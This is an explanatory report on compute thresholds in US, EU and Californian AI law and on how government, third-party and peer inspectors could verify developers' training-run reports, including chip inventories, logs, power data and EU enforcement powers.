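# Who inspects AI developers' reports on compute and training runs: government, third-party and peer inspectors

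## What AI developers must report about computing power, and who may check it

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers. The computing power this takes is called compute. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and several American states have written rules based on it. Some require developers to tell an authority how much compute a model took, or that it took more than a set amount. Others use the amount only to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report accidents.

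In either case, the developer makes the first count from its own records, and it takes on extra duties if the count is high. Its reports therefore need an inspector, meaning any person or body that checks them against evidence the developer does not fully control. Inspectors could be government agencies, private auditors, competing companies or rival states. They differ in what they understand, whom they depend on and how much a company would let them see.

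### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A training run is the use of a set of chips over a period to produce or modify a model. Developers measure its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use to rate their products. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, likens the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 survey of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the legal thresholds for models as operations per second, when they count total operations. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, ten times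 as much as 10^25.

A compute threshold is a total amount of compute above which a law treats a model or its developer differently. Lawmakers like the measure because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and few organisations can afford a very large run. But compute is a rough proxy for capability, since better algorithms can achieve the same results with less of it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want regulators to treat a threshold as a filter for deciding what needs closer scrutiny, and to keep updating it.

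The standard estimate multiplies four quantities:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds*

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives typical values. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Language-model training usually achieves 20 to 60 per cent of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Most large runs last two to four months.

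At full speed, 100,000 H100s, the size that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached in July 2024, would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in thirty days. The total would be 1.6 × 10^26 at 60 per cent utilisation and only 5 × 10^25 at 20 per cent, and the run would cross a threshold of 10^26 at about 39 per cent. Outsiders may learn how many chips a company owns and roughly when it used them, but utilisation is recorded in the developer's own logs. Estimates also depend on the number format, because halving the width of the numbers that a chip handles typically doubles its peak operations per second. An estimate that assumes the wrong format can therefore be out by a factor of two.

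The total can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data. Passing one token (a short piece of text) through a model takes about two operations for each of its parameters, or adjustable numbers. Working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more operations for each. The total compute is therefore approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations by this rule and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent.

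Deciding what compute to count is harder than adding it up, so an inspector could find every log in order and still dispute the total. Erben and colleagues would count the compute that directly updates the parameters of the released model and leave out abandoned experiments. They would also leave out the compute that another model uses to generate synthetic training data, although recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count. Combining models raises a similar problem. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the sum is 10^26 FLOP, but the largest single contribution is 10^25. They recommend using the largest contribution by default, but concede that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

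### The American reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

The United States was the first to write a computing threshold for reporting into policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, powerful general models with possible military or criminal uses. These companies had to report their training activities, who held the finished models' parameters, how the companies protected those parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

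Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report separately each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed, and a cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a standing rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit anything incomplete and seven days to clarify further points. A company that had reported once and then had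 nothing to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the rule would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

Some of the wording closed obvious loopholes. Training meant any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so developers could not leave out adjustments made after the main run. A multiplication combined with an addition, the basic step of AI arithmetic, counted as two operations, so developers could not halve their totals by counting it as one.

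The proposed rule included little about checking companies' reports. The bureau drafted it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records and premises. But the rule provided only for correspondence with the company. It set no schedule of visits, gave no outside body a role and required no evidence from anyone else. For models, it also did not expressly require a FLOP count. A company had to disclose that a training run exceeded the compute threshold, and the bureau could then request more information.

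Neither the order nor the proposed rule now requires developers to report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. The rule had not become final by November 2024, the date of the copy used for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, expands federal oversight of advanced models on a voluntary basis. It does not impose formal licensing or required preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

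### The European duty to notify

The EU's AI Act requires the kind of compute reporting that the United States dropped, at a threshold ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to show this. The provider may also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

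Every provider of a general-purpose model, including models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, must keep technical documentation and give the relevant parts to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. The documentation must state the computational resources used in training, for example as a number of FLOP, together with the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. An inspector in Europe can therefore compare the reported compute with the training time and energy consumption.

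The notification period depends on when a provider knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which the Act leaves open to argument. A developer typically plans its infrastructure three to twelve months before training, runs small trial models two to six weeks before, and commits the chips a few days to two weeks before. Erben and colleagues would start the period when the chips are committed, because the estimate is already good and most of the compute is still unused. The provider could then report its cluster specifications, expected utilisation, number format and planned duration, which are the inputs to the formula. If regulators waited for certainty, they would hear two to six months later, after the run had ended. The proposal works less well for a developer that updates one model continuously, because it doesn't commit chips at a single moment.

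These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission, which can evaluate models and fine providers, begins enforcing them in August 2026, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies published by the model-testing organisation METR.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many notifications the Commission should receive, so the Commission cannot tell from the notifications alone whether any are missing. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, with results ranging from 25 to about 2,000. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26. Epoch's figures are estimates, and developers seldom publish their training compute, so the true number is probably higher.

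### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers in this group whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

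New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to SB 53, with a more detailed framework and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Earlier drafts based coverage on both the amount and the cost of compute, but the legislature adopted California's combined thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue.

None of the duties that Kodama and Chen list under SB 53 requires a developer to report its compute figure. Compute determines which developers the law covers, and each developer applies that test itself. A company that puts its largest run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP concludes that it is not covered and files nothing. Under the European rules, a developer that understates its compute has still filed a figure, and an official can compare that figure with the energy records and penalise the developer if it is false. In California there may be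 no figure to check, so an inspector must first find the company and look for undeclared runs. An undeclared run is a training run that a developer should have reported but did not. Where a law uses compute only to determine coverage, the term means a run that should have brought its developer under the law but that the developer did not disclose.

Informed readers disagree about which developers SB 53 covers. CSIS treats the revenue test as a condition for the whole law and, working from Epoch's three models above 10^26, concludes that it would cover only xAI and OpenAI. Kodama and Chen, who cite the statute's definitions, apply the revenue test only to the upper tier, and they also name Google and Anthropic among the developers that California and EU law govern. Their reading of the tiers is better supported. Under that reading, a young company with a very large training run and almost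 no sales must still report incidents, but a list of well-known developers would miss it. Employees may be the state's best source of information about such companies. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation from retaliation, whereas New York's legislators removed the equivalent protection from the RAISE Act before it became law.

### Five inspectors and four questions

Five kinds of inspector could check developers' reports. A government inspector is an official of a public authority, such as the EU's AI Office, or an expert the authority appoints. A private auditor is a firm or non-profit that examines a developer for a fee or under a mandate. Illinois SB 315 makes such audits compulsory, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would license the auditors. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. A peer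 inspector is employed by a competitor, or lent by one to a common scheme, and is called a peer because both companies are subject to the same rules. A rival state might also send inspectors under an agreement that lets each side verify what the other's developers are doing.

Government, third-party and peer inspectors should all face the same four questions, and the first is whether they are competent. To check a compute report, an inspector must be able to recognise an implausible utilisation rate, know which number format a run used and tell an abandoned experiment from a stage of the final model. People mostly learn these skills at AI developers or at the companies that supply their chips and data centres.

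An inspector may not be independent of the developer. They may have worked for it or hope to, depend on it for fees, or benefit if it is embarrassed. A competitor's engineer, for example, has little reason to overlook an undeclared training run and some reason to allege one that never took place.

The information an inspector needs depends on the formula used to calculate compute. The formula based on chips and time requires facts about hardware, which developers guard less closely than a model's design or the size of its training data. The formula based on parameters and tokens requires both of those more sensitive facts. This has led to interest in managed access, meaning rules that let an inspector check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. How strict the rules must be depends on who is inspecting, because a figure that is harmless in a government file could be very useful to a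 rival laboratory.

Some inspectors can penalise a developer themselves when they find a breach, while others can only inform an authority, publish their findings or withdraw. The developer will know which kind it faces. The size of the penalty also matters. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

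## How an inspector checks a training-run report

An inspector who receives a compute report has to check whether the developer described its declared runs correctly and whether it carried out any others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They point out that a developer intent on cheating will choose the method the inspector is least likely to notice, so an inspection system is only about as strong as its weakest part. An inspector could confirm every figure in a report and still miss a run the developer left out.

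An inspector checks a declared run by comparing the developer's figures with records that should agree with them, and looks for undeclared runs by trying to establish what each chip was doing during the year. Governments have so far done little of either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking developers' reported compute figures.

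### A run close to the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, on 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. If utilisation averages 40 per cent, the total is:

*50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,184,000 = 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP*

If the developer states a utilisation of 35 per cent, the total falls to 9.1 × 10^25. A legal threshold of 10^26 lies between the two totals, and the run crosses it at a utilisation of 38.6 per cent. The developer can therefore escape the duty by lowering the stated utilisation by five percentage points, while reporting the true number of chips and dates.

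A developer may be able to mislead an inspector without lying, because engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the unique operations that the training requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation also counts operations that the chips repeat, often because recomputing an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. The same run could have a hardware utilisation of 40 per cent and a model utilisation of 35 per cent. Before looking at any logs, the inspector has to establish whether the law counts repeated operations and which measure the developer reported.

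The declared 60-day run also uses only 72 million chip-hours (one chip available for one hour), about 16 per cent of the 438 million that the fleet provides in a year. If the chips worked at the same rate for the other 305 days, they would perform another 5.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for five more runs above the threshold.

### Chips, logs and bills

An inspector can start with an inventory, choosing chips at random from the developer's list and comparing their serial numbers with those in the racks. The inspector should also choose chips in the building and look for them on the list, because a developer that wants to understate its compute will leave chips off it. The inspector needs to see the whole building for the same reason. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors examine nuclear facilities during construction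 to make sure they have no hidden rooms.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as an established and highly effective way to find out where chips are, although it is expensive and intrusive. They also describe how someone can defeat it. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China, in which dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already shipped. One defendant posed during the inspection as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the machines work, examine the stickers for tampering and verify the identity of their guides.

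The inspector next examines the scheduler logs. A scheduler is software that assigns a cluster's chips to jobs, and its logs show which job used which chips and when. They therefore supply two of the four quantities in the formula, the number of chips and the time. They also show what ran before and after the main job, which helps the inspector judge whether the developer has left out a stage that contributed to the final model.

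Checking utilisation takes another step. Training software normally logs how many tokens the cluster processes each second. If the model in the example has a trillion parameters, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 10^12 operations per token. The cluster would then process about 3.3 million tokens a second at 40 per cent utilisation and about 2.9 million at 35 per cent. Over 60 days, that would be 17.3 trillion and 15.1 trillion tokens. An inspector with access to the logs and the training data can look for this difference of 2.2 trillion tokens.

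An inspector without that access can only compare totals from different formulas. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator compare the estimate based on chips with the one based on parameters, and perhaps with a third based on energy consumption. They consider this highly feasible under the EU's documentation rules. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the mismatch they cite as evidence of non-compliance is more than tenfold. The comparison would not expose the false figure in the example, which is only 12.5 per cent below the true one, or a consistent set of invented figures.

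Bills are harder to falsify because another company issues them. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has records of their type, number and hours of use. Ansari rates these records as usable today. The records give an upper limit on the size of a run, since the developer may have left some of the chips idle or used them for something else. A developer that owns its data centres has no rental bills, so the inspector must rely on purchase invoices and electricity accounts. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial audits to check whether a company's spending matches the computing it reports.

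### Power, network traffic and staff

A large training run uses a lot of electricity for weeks. The language model BLOOM consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to Ansari. If each of the 50,000 chips in the example drew 700 watts, together they would use 840,000 kilowatt-hours a day. An inspector can therefore use meter readings to confirm that a cluster of about this size was busy for 60 days.

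Power readings are unlikely to show whether utilisation was 35 or 40 per cent. Baker and colleagues explain that the energy a chip needs for each operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and how often the chip fetches data from memory. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Meters on individual chips would give better estimates than one meter for the building, but may require changes to the server design.

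Network data helps an inspector identify what kind of work a cluster was doing. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, whereas chips that run a model for users can work with much less traffic to the outside. The inspector can compare the traffic with the declared job and ask why a cluster reported as serving customers had traffic typical of training.

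Inspectors can test almost any part of a report by interviewing staff. They might ask several engineers separately when the run began, which number format it used, how often it stopped and what happened to the earlier versions of the model. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A developer would find it difficult to hide a whole training run from so many people, but could more easily hide a false utilisation figure, because the engineers who know the true figure may never see the report.

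Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read the parts of the developer's declaration that concern their own work, on a supervised computer, and tell the inspector about anything that looks wrong. Every employee who visits the inspector would stay for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported a problem. But nobody knows how well interviews would work against a small, loyal group that had agreed to tell the same false story.

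### Re-running parts of the training

Developers regularly save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training so that they can resume after a failure. An inspector can re-run part of the training by loading one checkpoint, running the declared code on the declared data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. If the two match, that stretch of training probably happened as the developer described it. The match is rarely exact, because the same program can give slightly different results on the same chips, so the inspector has to decide in advance how much difference to accept.

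The run in the example contains 8,640 segments of ten minutes each. Re-running 60 of them, chosen at random, would take 500,000 chip-hours, about 0.7 per cent of the original run. The developer's own cluster could do it in ten hours, while an inspector with a separate cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need three weeks.

A re-run also provides evidence about utilisation, because the inspector can count the operations during it. If the sampled segments run at 40 per cent, the developer must explain why it reported an average of 35 per cent. It may have a good explanation, such as time lost to hardware failures, which the scheduler logs should confirm. But a dishonest developer might slow the re-run on purpose.

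Baker and colleagues list several ways to fool this test. A developer could join the records of separate runs, choose data that pushes the model towards a result it already has, or submit "training" code that merely copies in finished parameters. It could also leave earlier compute out of the total by presenting a partly trained model as the starting point. One defence is to generate the starting parameters and the order of the data from random numbers the inspector can verify. Another is to test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it should just have processed.

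Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. The developer must also adopt the random numbers before training starts, so an inspector who arrives later cannot use them. A random order is impossible when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

### How many records to check

No inspector can read every log or re-run every segment. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector draws *n* of them at random, the probability of drawing at least one false record is:

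*1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 5 per cent of the records are false and an inspector checks 60 at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. The total number of records hardly affects this. Detecting rarer false records takes far more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the misreporting of one record in a thousand.

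These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every false record in the sample. If half the false records look genuine, the probability of detection with 60 records falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and the inspector would need about 120 records to bring it back to 95. The developer must also hand over or seal its records before it learns which ones the inspector will choose, or it could correct those and leave the rest.

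Sampling is therefore of little help with the utilisation figure in the example. If the developer lowered the figure in every daily log, any log the inspector drew would be false, but the inspector might not recognise it as false. Sampling is much better at finding a hidden run. If an undeclared run took up 16 per cent of the fleet's chip-hours and the inspector picked 20 chip-hours at random from the whole year, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one belonged to the run. The inspector would then ask what that chip was doing in that hour, and the developer would have to produce convincing evidence of some other job.

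### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is the systematic form of this search. The inspector adds up the chip-hours the developer had available, subtracts those used by verified jobs and checks whether the remainder is large enough for an undeclared run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of its chips' activities. An inspector tests the register by re-running some of the jobs.

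The share of chip-hours an inspector must account for depends on the threshold. At 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 46 million chip-hours, or 10.6 per cent of the example fleet's year. An inspector who has accounted for 90 per cent of the chip-hours can therefore rule out such a run on those chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, needs 1.1 per cent, so the inspector would have to account for 99 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to leave substantial margins of error, which makes Europe's lower threshold much harder to check in this way on a large cluster.

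An inspector could check a report using three proposed methods of accounting. In the first, the inspector assumes that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently and calculates how many chip-hours they should have taken. In the second, the inspector estimates the total number of operations from the chips' power consumption and compares it with the number declared. In the third, the inspector examines the detailed pattern of each chip's power use or data traffic over time, and accepts only the hours in which the pattern fits a declared job.

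The result of the check depends on how efficiently the inspector assumes the chips ran. In the example, the developer declares 9.1 × 10^25 operations. If the inspector believes the chips could have achieved 40 per cent utilisation, those operations account for only 63 million of the 72 million chip-hours the run took. The other nine million would be enough for 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than a whole run at the European threshold. But an honest developer whose chips ran at 35 per cent would show the same gap. Assuming a lower utilisation would protect that developer, but it would also let a dishonest one leave some computation undeclared. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help inefficient developers to improve, and look at the pattern of power use where doubt remains.

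Most of the year's chip-hours will have gone on answering users' requests, running small experiments and generating synthetic data, or been lost to repairs and waiting. A developer hiding a training run has a reason to exaggerate all of these. It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code full of unnecessary calculations that it never performed. The inspector can look for duplicate jobs fairly easily, but padded code is harder to detect. The inspector can also consider whether a claimed use is plausible. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

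The accounts must also cover all of a developer's sites together. Scher and Thiergart warn that separate clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so a limit that exempted clusters of this size could fail to cover such a run.

### Chips the inspector does not know about

Compute accounting cannot detect a cluster that is missing from the inventory. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for missing clusters by keeping a map of large ones, based on public announcements, compulsory declarations and chip vendors' sales records. Satellite images and energy data could fill some of the gaps. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to map clusters thoroughly.

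A developer can also rent chips that never appear in its own inventory. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which an auditor examines how much computing capacity cloud companies have supplied to their customers. They consider these audits feasible within about a year but rate them as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive. Such an audit could identify a customer that had enough capacity for a reportable run but filed no report. A customer that splits its work among several cloud companies might use too little at each one to attract attention, so someone would have to combine the results.

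Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate a model's training compute from its test results. A model that performs far better than expected for its declared compute deserves a closer look. Better algorithms could also explain the gap, so it could justify an inspection but would not prove a breach.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a single system for checking declared training runs and searching for undeclared ones. Chips would save a digital fingerprint of the part of a model in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a record of a training run that led to it. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a secret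 stock.

The number of visits would be manageable for very large runs. To catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP with 90 per cent probability, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year from an owner of 100,000. To find any run of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, they would need to examine 232,000 a year. Shavit assumed that one person could check 1,000 chips a year, which gives 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But the estimate depends on chips that reliably keep these fingerprints, and two years later Erben and colleagues still described the necessary technology as unavailable.

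### What inspectors can do now

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they had reviewed needed years of research. Physical visits were an exception: inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record traffic between chips
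- sensors that measure power and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- staff interviews
- national intelligence

The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

Software that classifies a chip's work is further advanced. Ansari reports that in the best-known result, classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. The measurements came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which was recorded on a university computing cluster. Jobs on such a cluster are far smaller than a leading company's training runs, and the people who ran them were not trying to disguise them. No one has systematically tested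 the classifiers against deliberate evasion, and they become less accurate when a developer splits its training between providers. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detection from power data alone.

Even a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and the classifier correctly labels about 95 per cent of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten of the large runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong. An inspector could use the flags to decide which logs to read first, but could not penalise anyone based on the flags alone.

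A device specified by Cankaya and colleagues would give stronger evidence. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and records a fingerprint of everything that passes through them. An inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. The device would make it difficult to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not prevent the training run itself. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built one, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

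*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. These processors could jointly certify that training a model used less than a given number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure. That would resolve the example at the start of this section, but the enclosures and processors still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms within chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them.

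Most of this research assumes that the cheater is a government with help from its intelligence services. A company subject to domestic law has fewer ways to deceive inspectors and more to fear from its own employees. Scher and Thiergart also note that greater access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector with the legal power to read logs, obtain bills and question staff could therefore probably detect a large undeclared run on known chips today. Detecting a utilisation figure that is wrong by five percentage points would be harder, and would require someone who understands training software and can see the developer's most sensitive records.

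An ordinary auditor could check the inventory and the bills, but engineers with experience of large training runs must handle the logs and the re-runs. The durations in the table are rough estimates for one run at one site. The inventory estimate is based on Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year.

| Check | Access | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Entry to the whole data centre, list of serial numbers | Auditing, basic knowledge of servers | About three weeks for one person to check 60 chips |
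| Scheduler and training logs | Internal logs, model size, amount of training data | Experience of running large training jobs | One to several weeks |
| Bills and compute provisioning audits | Accounts of the developer and its cloud providers | Auditing, knowledge of cloud contracts | One to several weeks |
| Power and network data | Meter readings and traffic records, ideally for each server | Data-centre and chip engineering | Days for existing records, months to install new meters |
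| Staff interviews | Private meetings with engineers and data-centre staff | Interviewing, with technical advice | One to several weeks |
| Re-running 60 ten-minute segments | Code, data and checkpoints, plus a secure cluster | Machine-learning engineering and computer security | Ten hours on 50,000 chips or three weeks on 1,000, plus weeks of preparation |
| Accounting for all chip-hours | Records of every job at every site | All of the above | Months at first, then continuous work |

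## Government inspectors and the experts they appoint

A government can compel a developer to answer questions and punish it for lying, which other inspectors cannot do on their own. The European Union's AI Act sets out such powers in detail. *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* evaluations of models, *Article 93* corrective measures and *Article 101* fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, adds the rules for carrying out an evaluation and imposing a fine.

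### From a request for information to a fine

A case normally starts with questions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Commission may then demand the technical documentation that every provider must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

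If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after its scientific panel of outside experts raises a formal alert. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, which can include access to the source code, the model's parameters and the hosting infrastructure. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

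The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A provider that could read the test questions might adjust the model to pass them, or work out what the officials suspected. But without the logs, the provider has no record of its own, so if it later disputes the result, it will have to rely on the Commission's account of the tests.

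The Commission may then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, where it has initial evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage, it may order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, without waiting for formal proceedings.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and may ask to see the Commission's file. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of about €500 million, where the two limits are equal, the maximum is roughly 15 times California's under SB 53.

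Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access to a model. The Commission has five years to act, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

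### Choosing and removing experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can advertise for candidates, keep a standing list of them, and later choose from that list without another competition. It can also run a procurement procedure or directly appoint members of the scientific panel as its experts.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, and any contracts the expert has had with any provider, including the one under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. Each expert must file a declaration of interest, protect confidential information and maintain suitable security.

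A provider may send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. This high standard makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another. The Commission may also end the appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

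The rules are weaker on what experts do after their appointment ends. The Implementing Regulation requires them to stay independent during the appointment, but sets no waiting period before they can take a job with a developer. It is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts whom an accused provider hires to read the Commission's unredacted file. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation. An appointed expert could therefore be hoping to work for a developer next year, and a search of past contracts would miss that conflict of interest.

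*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the rules for the scientific panel. The panel has at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and publish their declarations of interest. During their term they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if at least a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

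### Whether the powers reach a compute figure

The Commission can use Article 91 to demand a compute figure, because providers must document the computing resources they used in training. Article 91 also lets it request "any additional information" it needs to judge compliance, which could include scheduler logs, cloud bills and electricity accounts. The Commission can fine a provider for a false figure even if the model is harmless.

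The power to evaluate is narrower. Article 92 provides for access to a model, and the Implementing Regulation mentions the infrastructure that hosts it, but neither mentions the training cluster or its logs. The Commission could argue that its evaluators should have the same access as the provider's employees, who can read the training records. The provider could reply that access must concern the model. The question is still open because the powers are so new.

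Neither article gives officials a right to enter a data centre and count the chips. But the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7 just before enforcement began.

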